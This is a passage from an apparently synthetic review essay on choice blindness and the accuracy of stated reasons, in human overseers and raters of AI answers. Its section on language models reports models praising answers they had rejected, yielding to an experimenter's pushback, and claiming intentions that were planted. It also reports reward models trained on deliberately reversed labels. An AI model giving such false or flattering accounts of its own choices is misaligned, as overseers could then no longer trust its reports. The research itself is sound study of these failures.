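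Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to find such people. In the first, 41 participants saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one they thought others had rated more beautiful. On eight trials, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds after the choice, while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. The participant then explained the choice. At the end, the experimenters revealed the swaps and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

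Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once, and 92% when reports on the sheet are included. They wrongly marked fewer than one pair each on average. Their pupils widened after swaps, including those they didn't comment on. Ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, then gave reasons for the pictures on the screen.

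The second experiment had 23 participants and, like many earlier studies, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at once, but about a quarter went unreported throughout. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment.

| Experiment | Options | Swaps reported at once | Reported at once or later |
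|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Faces on cards | 13% | At most 26% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | About 25% | 28.5% to 37.2% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

People grow suspicious after several swaps, which explains part of the difference in immediate reports. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, only 24% of participants reported the first swap immediately, although 76% later marked it on the sheet.

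Grassi and colleagues' evidence of covert detection, which they call conclusive, is strong for the colour photographs. Before the experimenters revealed anything, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special.

The evidence is weaker for individual swaps, because people marked the sheet after learning that swaps had occurred. They could have worked out the answer by seeing a pair and realising that they had explained the picture they liked less, a possibility Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. People's explanations for staying silent are also stated reasons, given afterwards and mostly picked from a list, so anyone who distrusts such reasons should be wary of these too.

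Pupil size also doesn't show whether people noticed the swaps they didn't report. It differed between swapped and unswapped trials, but not between reported and unreported swaps. An earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, which they attributed to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reply that people could often identify the swaps later. This is a reasonable answer for the swaps people remembered, but not for the faces they never identified.

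Covert detection means that the share of unreported swaps is only an upper limit on the share that people missed. It also weakens the claim that citing a feature of the wrong face is indisputable confabulation, because someone who is playing along can cite one too. But it probably does not explain most of the silence in the 2005 experiment. Even after interviewers revealed the trick, participants reported noticing at most 15% of the swaps they had not commented on at first. Many of them may really have believed that they were holding the face they chose, because strangers' faces are hard to remember, the choice was quick, and the card trick was very convincing.

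### What makes people speak up

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues varied how far people trusted the experimenter. Halfway through a computerised face experiment with 77 students, two of the three groups saw a fake error message, and an actor posing as a researcher dealt with it either confidently or helplessly. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the helpless researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the swap after that, the groups no longer differed significantly.

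In two further experiments, people who had read or heard that the researchers were inexperienced or unreliable also reported more of the early swaps. They claimed slightly more swaps that had not happened, too. This suggests that distrust made people more willing to blame the experimenter as well as better at noticing swaps. Detection also depends on how researchers question people. Marchant and colleagues cite an interview study in which it rose from 33% to 80%.

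Making it easy to reject a swap doesn't remove the effect. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face" on every trial, and the participants still accepted 77% of ordinary swaps. The button probably makes complaining less awkward, but people who noticed a swap and had no strong preference could also accept it.

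Vogel and colleagues also made the computer pull the mouse cursor towards the face the person had not chosen. When that face then appeared, people accepted it only 27% of the time. When the face they had chosen appeared despite the pull, they rejected it on 59% of trials. People seem to infer what they chose partly from whether their hand movement went as intended.

### Whether people come to prefer what they defended

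If people who defend a swapped choice later prefer it, the false explanation has consequences beyond the conversation. Johansson and colleagues reported this change in preference in 2008 and again in *Choice blindness and preference change* (2014). In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues found a possible flaw in both studies. Immediately after each choice, participants rated the two faces one at a time, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen. They might simply have given the first face the higher rating. Johansson's 2014 study added a later rating in random order, but the earlier rating could have influenced it.

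Taya and colleagues avoided this by having 32 people in Singapore rate every face separately, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. Participants immediately reported only 17% of the swaps, although 75% of participants had mentioned a problem by the time they finished answering general questions about the task. The table gives the results for the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later. Each figure is how much more attractive they rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standardised units.

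| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a swapped choice weakened the original preference and explaining a real one strengthened it, but neither effect lasted. Even on the same day, people on average still preferred the face they had originally chosen. They reversed their preference for 24% of swapped pairs and 15% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

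Vogel and colleagues found no significant change after ordinary swaps when people chose again from the same pairs, although their data were too weak to rule one out. They did find a change after people mistakenly rejected the face they wanted, with the odds of choosing it again 2.6 times lower. Changes in political attitudes may last longer. Strandberg and colleagues reported lasting changes in 2018, and Vogel and colleagues cite evidence that a change can persist for at least a week.

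Vogel and colleagues also take such changes in preference as a sign that people sincerely accept the swap. Grassi and colleagues object that people with little preference may knowingly change their minds and then forget what they originally chose. Preferences would change under either account, so we can't tell from the change alone whether the explanation was sincere.

The result for real choices may matter more to overseers than the result for swapped ones. If giving a reason strengthens the judgement it supports, an overseer who wrongly writes "too close to the shelf" as the reason for a stop could become slightly more inclined to stop robots near shelves. The reason would then be partly true of later stops, even though it was false for the first. But Taya and colleagues measured liking for faces, and participants who gave explanations also saw the face again, which may have caused part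 of the effect.

### From swapped pictures to real interventions

Swap experiments don't measure how often people misexplain acts they really performed, because anyone who accepts a swap is explaining a choice they never made, and no true explanation of it exists. Swapped trials can't distinguish someone who normally remembers their reasons perfectly from someone who never does, since both might explain the wrong photograph fluently. None of the figures from these experiments is therefore an estimate of the mismatch rate, including the 87% of swaps that passed without comment in 2005.

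Overseers rarely face such a swap, because they usually know whether they pressed the stop button. Vogel and colleagues' results with the cursor suggest that people notice when an action does not feel like their own. Confusion is more likely when a person and a machine share control. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which a computer secretly corrected some of skilled typists' mistakes and inserted new ones. The typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. An overseer who reaches for the brake just as an automatic safety system stops the robot might likewise give reasons for a stop that the system made.

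A researcher could test this by showing overseers recordings from their own shift and presenting some moments when they let the robot continue as moments when they stopped it. If the overseers explained these false stops, the researcher would also have to check whether they believed they had made them. Wu's swaps of AI answers and all other experiments of this kind require the same check.

A more common risk is that the overseer remembers the stop correctly but takes the reason from whatever is on the screen. After the warehouse robot stops, the incident form might show a camera image and a low distance reading, but no audio. These would suggest "too close to the shelf" much as the wrong photograph suggests dark hair. If Rebouillat and colleagues are right about how people combine memory with outside cues, an overseer who clearly heard the motor would still report the noise, while one who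 only half noticed it would be more likely to give the reason suggested by the screen. Nobody has tested this with overseers.

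## Swapped choices among people and models that rate AI answers

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of AI answers and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model to score new answers, then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. Like overseers, the raters make judgements that train a learning system, but they read at their own pace and never have to stop a machine. Wu ran a swap experiment on such raters, tested language models in the same role, and measured how wrong choices affect a reward model.

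### Fifty raters and 200 swapped answers

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person read 20 short conversations and, for each one, picked the better of two possible AI answers. After each of ten of these choices, Wu showed the person one answer alone on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the person had rejected.

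Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. They did not object to the other 182 (91%), which is close to the 87% in Johansson and colleagues' experiment with faces. The 95% confidence interval for the 91%, 86.2% to 94.2%, is probably too narrow, because it treats the swaps as independent although each person contributed four. Eleven people made all the objections, and nine of the other 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

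Wu also sorted the written reasons by which answer they described.

| Written reason | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% | This was not the answer they had selected |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | It gave more detail on what Columbus wanted, which the displayed answer did not |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% | It had a clear list of steps, which the chosen answer did not |
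| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% | It was a good response and they liked it |

### Why the 21% matters more than the 91%

The 91% includes many reasons that may be true. The person who mentioned Columbus was describing the answer they had originally picked, and may have been reporting why they picked it. Wu sees such cases as a sign of implicit memory, but someone who wrote from memory without rereading the page would have written the same thing. A vague reason such as "I like it" fits either answer.

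The clear evidence of confabulation comes from the 21% who praised something that only the rejected answer contained, since that can't have been why they chose the other one. They account for 42 of the 182 unchallenged swaps, or 23%, close to the 20% in McLaughlin and Somerville's pension study.

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that traced the name to Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning and which people came to associate with the Devil. The next page showed the rejected answer instead. That answer confused Lucifer with a planet and described it as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate because it gave the planet's brightness ranking, which the chosen answer had not included.

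The true rate of confabulation could be higher than 21%, since some of the vague reasons may also have been invented. It could also be lower if some participants noticed the swap but didn't say so. Wu considers such covert detection irrelevant to developers, who would record the same choice either way, but it matters to anyone who collects reasons.

The sorting is also uncertain because language models did most of it. Two models classified whether each participant had objected, and their results always matched. But they counted only explicit statements that the displayed answer was the wrong one. Participants who only criticised the answer were counted as having missed the swap, although criticising an answer they had supposedly preferred suggests that something seemed wrong to them. Four other models traced the reasons to one answer or the other, and Wu reports a manual check of all the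 results. Three more models then checked the reasons traced to the swapped answer, which led to 13 reclassifications, a large number for a category that ended up with 42 cases.

The page design probably made the swaps easier to miss, because participants saw only one answer while writing their reasons. Professional rating platforms often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap much more obvious. Ordinary rating work also seldom requires a written reason. Having to write one may make people look more carefully, or it may push them to give a reason even if they don't remember their choice. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with both answers visible or with professional raters.

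### Whether the raters had a preference to explain

People may accept a swap easily because they hardly preferred either answer. Wu took the pairs from a public dataset that recorded an earlier rater's choice for each. The participants agreed with those choices only 56.1% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste, so a better test is whether the same person chooses the same answer twice.

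*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. The other 24 comparisons aren't all reversals, because people could also rate the two answers about the same.

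Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a settled preference. Some are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give only because the task requires them. Others are preferences people construct on the spot from whatever seems important. To look for both, they searched two public datasets for people who scored similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

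In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, 136 of 683 similar pairs showed such a gap. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request to an AI is, 240 of 673 did. But the PluriHarms figures cover only seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differed in harmfulness, so some of the gaps were appropriate. On the three equivalent pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

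PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as confusion about the task and 2% as genuine but unsettled views. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification is also partly circular, because the coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, and they attributed all the inconsistent scores for greetings and similar small talk to non-attitudes.

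The inconsistency can affect what a developer concludes from the ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be lenient. Part of the difference may arise because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

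Ghafouri and colleagues argue against careless rating as an explanation, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining raters handled unambiguous requests sensibly but still gave very different scores to reworded ones. The researchers concede that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are across such datasets, or whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

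Something still leads a rater without a settled preference to pick one answer, perhaps its position on the screen or a phrase that stood out. But when asked for a reason, the rater may describe a considered judgement that they never made. The figures from raters therefore probably apply best to interventions that could easily have gone the other way, like the choice among identical stockings.

### Language models that explain a choice they did not make

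Developers also use language models as raters because they are cheaper than people. Wu gave each of fifteen models 200 pairs of answers and asked it to choose one answer from each pair and explain why. The next message thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. The model's first reply stayed in the conversation, so the model could check it.

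Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. In a pilot, one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, accepted the false statement once in 100 trials. It had dismissed an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, but praised the same answer as focused, clear and relevant after being told that it had preferred it.

Wu then repeated the test but had the models first give only the letter of their choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models, while six still rejected the false statement almost every time and one accepted it less often. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring. This conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1, which apparently relied on its written reasoning and often overlooked the single letter that recorded its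 choice. It fits the six unaffected models less well, though they may have read that letter or compared the answers again.

Models that remembered their choice correctly did not always keep it. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data. An explanation written after such a message may reflect the experimenter's opinion more than whatever produced the first choice.

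Some evidence suggests that models can draw on more than the visible text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researcher inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when the researcher also added a representation of that word to the model's earlier internal activity, the model claimed it had meant to write it. The model therefore seems to have consulted a trace of its earlier processing, and falsifying that trace led it to claim an intention it had not had.

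In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as 19 models wrote their answers. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been replaced, although the models' predictions became less certain after each replacement. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or the user's question. One model apologised for "Rowboat" and said it had meant to say "That's all!" The models were fairly small, and their remarks were spontaneous because Cetoli did not ask them what had happened. Confabulation also requires believing one's own explanation, and it is an open question whether a language model can do this.

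Other researchers have planted cues for AI raters instead of swapping their choices. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models pairs of equivalent summaries, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to older software. When they reversed the labels, the models changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The explanations also changed considerably when a label didn't change the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the wording differed, not whether the explanations were true, so the result isn't a rate of false reasons.

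Labels affect human raters too, though less. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were reversed. Chance variation aside, the labels must therefore have decided at least 13.7% of people's choices and 34.3% of the models'. Haverals and Martin also found that raters judged the same features in opposite ways depending on who they thought wrote the passage. A rater who praises a passage's style may be naming a quality they see only because of the label.

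### Reward models trained on flipped choices

For the last experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs of answers after randomly reversing some of the recorded choices. A reward model gives each answer a score. During training, it treats the gap *m* between two scores as a prediction of how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

Wu measured the average gap between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers on pairs with unaltered choices. The gap halved when 16.3% of the training choices were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher, barely changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of choices reversed and by 2.5 points with 20%, so a developer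 who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the reversals.

A model can show a smaller gap between two answers and still rate the better one higher. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20. If a computer reverses 16.3% of their choices at random, the recorded share falls to 0.837 × 0.9 + 0.163 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77, which corresponds to a gap of 1.21. The gap almost halves, but the same answer stays ahead. With enough data, randomly reversing fewer than 50% of choices would shrink the model's gaps without changing which answers it rates higher.

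Real training data is limited, so some preferences did change. With 10% of choices reversed, the smaller model's preferences differed from those of its uncorrupted version on 11% of pairs, although part of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 chatbot answers. With half of the choices reversed, the selected answers were no better than random ones, as expected, because such data contains no information about what people prefer. The corrupted models' scores for the selected answers still rose with the number of candidates. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but any scoring method would produce this rise, since adding candidates can't lower the highest score.

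These results concern wrong choices, not wrong reasons. The participants in the human experiment chose before Wu swapped the answers, so neither the 91% nor the 21% estimates how many recorded choices are wrong. The reward models received no written reasons. In the warehouse, a form that wrongly gave the shelf as the reason would not affect an agent trained only on when the overseer pressed the stop button.

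The experiment applies to stated reasons only by analogy. False reasons are unlikely to be random, because overseers who don't know why they stopped a robot will tend to name the same few plausible causes. Wu's results suggest that the pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. Reversing a random 30% of choices changed 20% of the smaller model's preferences, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls changed 40%.

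## Comparing stated reasons with the pattern of past decisions

Experimenters who plant a cue or swap a choice interfere with the decision they ask about. Policy capturing avoids this by estimating how much weight a person gives each cue from many ordinary decisions. Comparing those weights with the ones the person reports can show how well they know their own habits.

### Estimating one overseer's weights

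Suppose an overseer watches eight short recordings of the warehouse robot and rates each one from 0 to 10 for how much they want to stop the robot. In each recording, the robot is near the shelf or clear of it, its motor is noisy or quiet, and it moves fast or slowly. Every combination appears once.

| | Quiet, slow | Quiet, fast | Noisy, slow | Noisy, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the shelf | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
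| Near the shelf | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The four noisy recordings have an average rating of 7.5 and the four quiet ones 2.0, so the weight for noise is 5.5. The same subtraction gives 2.0 for nearness and 1.0 for speed. If each cue counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the fitted policy is:

rating ≈ 0.5 + 5.5 × noise + 2.0 × nearness + 1.0 × speed

The researcher then asks how important each cue was, again from 0 to 10. An overseer who answers 8 for nearness, 4 for speed and 2 for noise has poor self-insight, because the correlation between these answers and the fitted weights is about −0.60. For an overseer who answers 3, 2 and 9, the correlation is almost 1.

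Real studies need many more cases, especially when overseers only decide yes or no. They also need the cases in which the overseer let the robot continue, because researchers can't tell what distinguishes the stops if the log contains nothing else.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

The most thorough recent test is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies involved 1,144 people in the United States, 723 of whom made 100 choices each, either between two rental homes or between two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

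Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and reported whether they had used them:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much

Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues instead fitted six models to each person's choices, one for weighing and adding and five for the possible shortcuts and combinations of them. In each model, an option's value *V* is the sum of its attribute scores multiplied by the person's weights, and the chance of choosing option A over option B is:

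probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)))

The number *b* is higher for people who choose the higher-valued option more consistently. A shortcut restricts the other numbers. For someone who decides on a single attribute, for example, one weight is 1 or −1 and the other eight are 0. When the researchers simulated people whose decision methods were known, the fitting procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

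| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the right method about 17% of the time. People therefore knew a good deal about what they had valued, but less about how they had combined those considerations.

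These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the specialists predicted the share of correctly named methods almost exactly, at 36%.

Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, so the remaining 421 participants acted as observers. Each watched all the choices of one earlier participant, pressed the same buttons, and received a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than those of the people who had made the choices, even though those people received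 no such bonus.

The observers scored high enough on homes to suggest that much of the accuracy could come from noticing a pattern in the choices. The choosers' advantage might also come from general self-knowledge, such as knowing that they hate small homes, rather than from awareness of how they made the decision. Morris and colleagues think general self-knowledge is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically. But they accept that neither result rules it out. Both kinds of knowledge would help a designer with familiar cues, but general self-knowledge would be of little use for a cue the overseer had never thought about, such as a particular motor noise.

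Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance. The method a person used, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of this variation. No personal characteristic the researchers measured, including reasoning test scores and answers to introspection questionnaires, reliably predicted accuracy. A company probably couldn't select accurate overseers by asking how well they know themselves. It would have to compare each person's reports with their decisions.

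### Conditions that may not hold for overseers

Every attribute in the model was also a labelled row in the table, so participants only had to say which of the nine visible items had mattered. An overseer watching a moving robot has no such list, and influences such as a faint noise are not labelled. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of influences that are less explicit in a situation.

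The table also limits what the high correlations mean. The researchers randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A milder preference for one side would have made someone's choices look less consistent, but the model would not have counted it as a cue they failed to report. The results are therefore compatible with the stocking study, because the same person could know that they cared more about size than kitchens without knowing that they favoured the option on the right.

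At the start, the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not tell them they would have to report it. Participants also had to wait seven seconds before each choice. A company could easily give overseers the same instruction, but an overseer cannot wait seven seconds when a robot is about to hit something. Every participant received the instruction, so nobody knows how much it helped. Overseers who are observing their own thinking may also watch the robot less closely.

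About half the people in the home studies used a single attribute, and they could score perfectly just by naming it. In the film study, only 15% used a single attribute. This explains part of the high scores but not most of them, since removing these people lowered the correlations by only about 0.05. Some overseers probably rely on one cue, such as any unusual sound, and their reasons should be easier to give if they have noticed that cue.

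The sample was also favourable, because the researchers dropped about a fifth of the people they recruited as choosers, including those who misunderstood the questions or admitted to paying little attention. A company's log includes the decisions of tired and distracted overseers. Overseers also usually know which reasons their employer expects, whereas nobody had specified what counted as a good reason for renting a home.

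### English magistrates deciding on bail

When a case is adjourned, magistrates in England and Wales, most of them part-time volunteers, decide whether to release the defendant, with or without conditions, or keep them in custody. The law requires them to consider factors including the seriousness of the offence, previous convictions and ties to the community.

Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, mailed 41 invented cases to magistrates, and 81 magistrates completed them. The cases varied in nine cues: the defendant's gender, race, age, record and community ties, the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the prosecution's request and the police's earlier bail decision. Dhami combined the cues so that none were correlated. She used 27 cases to fit each magistrate's policy, seven to test that policy on new decisions, and seven repeats to check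 consistency. The magistrates then ranked the cues by importance.

One model weighted each cue and added up the results. Another, which Dhami called the Matching Heuristic, checked cues in order and stopped at the first one that pointed to conditions or custody. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version of this rule checked only one cue. One magistrate's rule depended only on whether the offence was more serious than the lowest category.

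The evidence that magistrates relied on one cue is weaker than it first appears. The Matching Heuristic correctly described 74.0% of decisions in the 27 cases used for fitting, and a model that weighed many cues described 73.6%. On the seven new cases, the heuristic described 65.6% and the weighing model 59.3%, a difference of less than half a case per magistrate. Counting the cues that favoured a strict decision reached 63.0%.

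Dhami and Ayton (2001) published a journal article on magistrates' bail decisions under the same title. In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, Bröder (2002) applied the article's fitting procedure to simulated data and found that the conclusions drawn from the procedure were not valid. Magistrates may still have used very few cues, but the procedure can't establish that they did.

The stated rankings hardly resembled the fitted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.09, and only one magistrate's was statistically significant. Of the 61 magistrates with a one-cue rule, 13 ranked that cue first, compared with about seven expected from random rankings. As a group, the magistrates placed the considerations named in the law higher than they ranked in the fitted policies, and placed gender, the prosecution's request and the police's decision lower.

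The model often predicted the wrong decision and may have identified the wrong cue, so the other 48 magistrates are not evidence of a 79% mismatch rate. When cues tied in predictive value, the procedure selected the one that came earlier in the case description. Gender apparently came first, which may have inflated the number of magistrates who seemed to rely on it.

Rank correlation is also a poor test of someone who uses a single cue, because the order of the unused cues is arbitrary in both rankings. Suppose a magistrate correctly ranks the one important cue first out of nine and orders the other eight at random. The top cue guarantees agreement on only eight of the 36 pairs of cues, so the expected correlation is 8/36, or 0.22, even though the magistrate has named the only cue that mattered. The observed 0.09 is lower still, but it falls much less short of perfect self-insight than it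 appears to.

Some magistrates may also have known their reasons and preferred not to admit them. Dhami describes the rankings as publicly stated policies and distinguishes them from what magistrates privately think they do. One bench chairman had written to her, worried that the study raised the issue of race. A magistrate who gave weight to gender but ranked it last may have been protecting their reputation rather than confabulating, and the ranking would be the same in both cases. Overseers face similar pressure if a safety manual lists the acceptable grounds for stopping a robot.

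The magistrates' confidence also did not correlate with their consistency. On average, they rated their certainty that they had made the appropriate decision at 8.3 out of 10. Their agreement with their own earlier decisions on the repeated cases averaged 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Doctors, burglars and the problem of asking for weights

People may know how they decide but struggle to express it in numbers. A recognition test avoids this problem. The researcher shows each person several people's fitted policies and asks them to pick out their own. Researchers including Reilly and Doherty (1992, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*) have argued for such tests, and Dhami suggests using them with magistrates. The results can be compared with chance, which is 5% for someone choosing among 20 policies.

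In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. Some policies were the doctors' own statements, and others came from statistical models of their decisions. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones modelled from their decisions. One would expect people to recognise an account they had given themselves more easily than a set of calculated weights, so the result counts against treating the stated policies as a record of something the doctors firmly knew. However, equal recognition alone doesn't show whether they did well or badly at both.

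In another study in the same article, researchers recorded which pieces of information 30 family doctors looked at while deciding on prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of how much each piece had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what had affected their decisions. This suggests that the doctors' stated weights may reflect what they looked at. For example, a doctor might check every patient's age and rate it as important even if it never changed the prescription.

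This fits the distinction between reporting what one attended to and reporting what caused a decision. It may also help explain why people choosing homes did so well. They probably looked mostly at the attributes they cared about, so by reporting what they attended to, they would also have reported their weights fairly accurately. An overseer who constantly checks the distance display but acts on sounds would be more like the doctors.

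Burglars were the most accurate experts in this group of studies at identifying what influenced their own decisions. In *Simply criminal*, Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011) showed 40 burglars 20 photographs of homes and asked whether anyone was in. The burglars described in their own words what had influenced each decision, and at the end they rated the overall importance of eight cues. Most of them correctly identified the most important cue in the policy fitted to their decisions, which was usually a vehicle outside.

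A parked car is an obvious sign that someone is at home, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect accurate reports here. Burglars also have no official list of proper reasons that they are expected to follow. Snook and colleagues fitted the burglars' decisions with the same heuristic that Dhami used for the magistrates, so Bröder's objection may apply here too.

The burglars' remarks about individual photographs agreed better with the fitted policies than their overall ratings did. This finding is more useful for overseers, who also explain one decision at a time when they fill in an incident form. But the burglars could mention whatever they liked about each photograph and had to rate a fixed list at the end, so the timing or the wording of the questions could explain the difference.

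### How an accurate report can look false

Rakow (2014, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*) points out that a test of self-insight compares two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by fitting a statistical model to their decisions and the other by asking them. When the two disagree, researchers have usually attributed the disagreement to the person's poor self-insight, but the statistical model can be wrong instead.

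Cues that occur together are the most common difficulty. Suppose an overseer stops the robot whenever its motor is noisy, and truthfully reports this. The motor strains in narrow aisles, so over 100 passes the cues combine like this:

| | Near the shelf | Clear of the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy motor | 45 passes, all stopped | 5 passes, all stopped |
| Quiet motor | 5 passes, none stopped | 45 passes, none stopped |

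If the log doesn't record sound, a model that uses only distance will predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly, and the overseer's accurate report then looks like a confabulation. Adding sound to the log helps, but the two cues predict different decisions in only ten passes, so a few inconsistent decisions among those ten could change which cue appears to fit better.

Real decisions have this problem too. Dhami also observed hearings in two courts over four months. The Matching Heuristic, using three cues that the magistrates tended not to name as important, described about 95% of the decisions it was fitted to. In one court, the rule included the police's bail decision but not the defendant's record. The two were correlated, so magistrates who went by the record would often have seemed to follow the police. Dhami found most other cues only weakly related and considered it reasonable to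 treat them as independent.

A model of the wrong form can mislead even when the cues are uncorrelated. For example, an overseer might stop the robot only when it is both noisy and near the shelf. If all four combinations of noise and nearness are equally common, a model that adds up weights gives each cue a weight of 0.5. Noise then has the same weight everywhere in the model, which conflicts with the overseer's correct statement that noise doesn't matter when the robot is clear of the shelf.

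Additive models predict well even when people use other rules, so a good fit doesn't reveal this kind of mistake. Dhami notes that people often say their use of one cue depends on another, yet adding these interactions to a model usually improves its predictions very little. People may exaggerate how subtle their judgements are, or the simple model may hide the subtlety. Dhami also describes comparisons by Dawes and Corrigan in which equal weights predicted new outcomes better than fitted ones in two of four tasks. If very different weights can predict about equally well, accurate prediction doesn't show that the fitted weights are the person's own.

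Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants weighed and added all the attributes in the way earlier research had assumed. Older studies may therefore have found poor self-insight in some people who described themselves correctly, because the studies fitted the wrong model to their decisions. Morris and colleagues also call their own accuracy figures lower bounds, because errors in the model add noise. This is reasonable for random errors, but not when the model omits an influence that the person doesn't notice, such as a preference for one side of the screen, because the comparison never tests whether the person knows about it.

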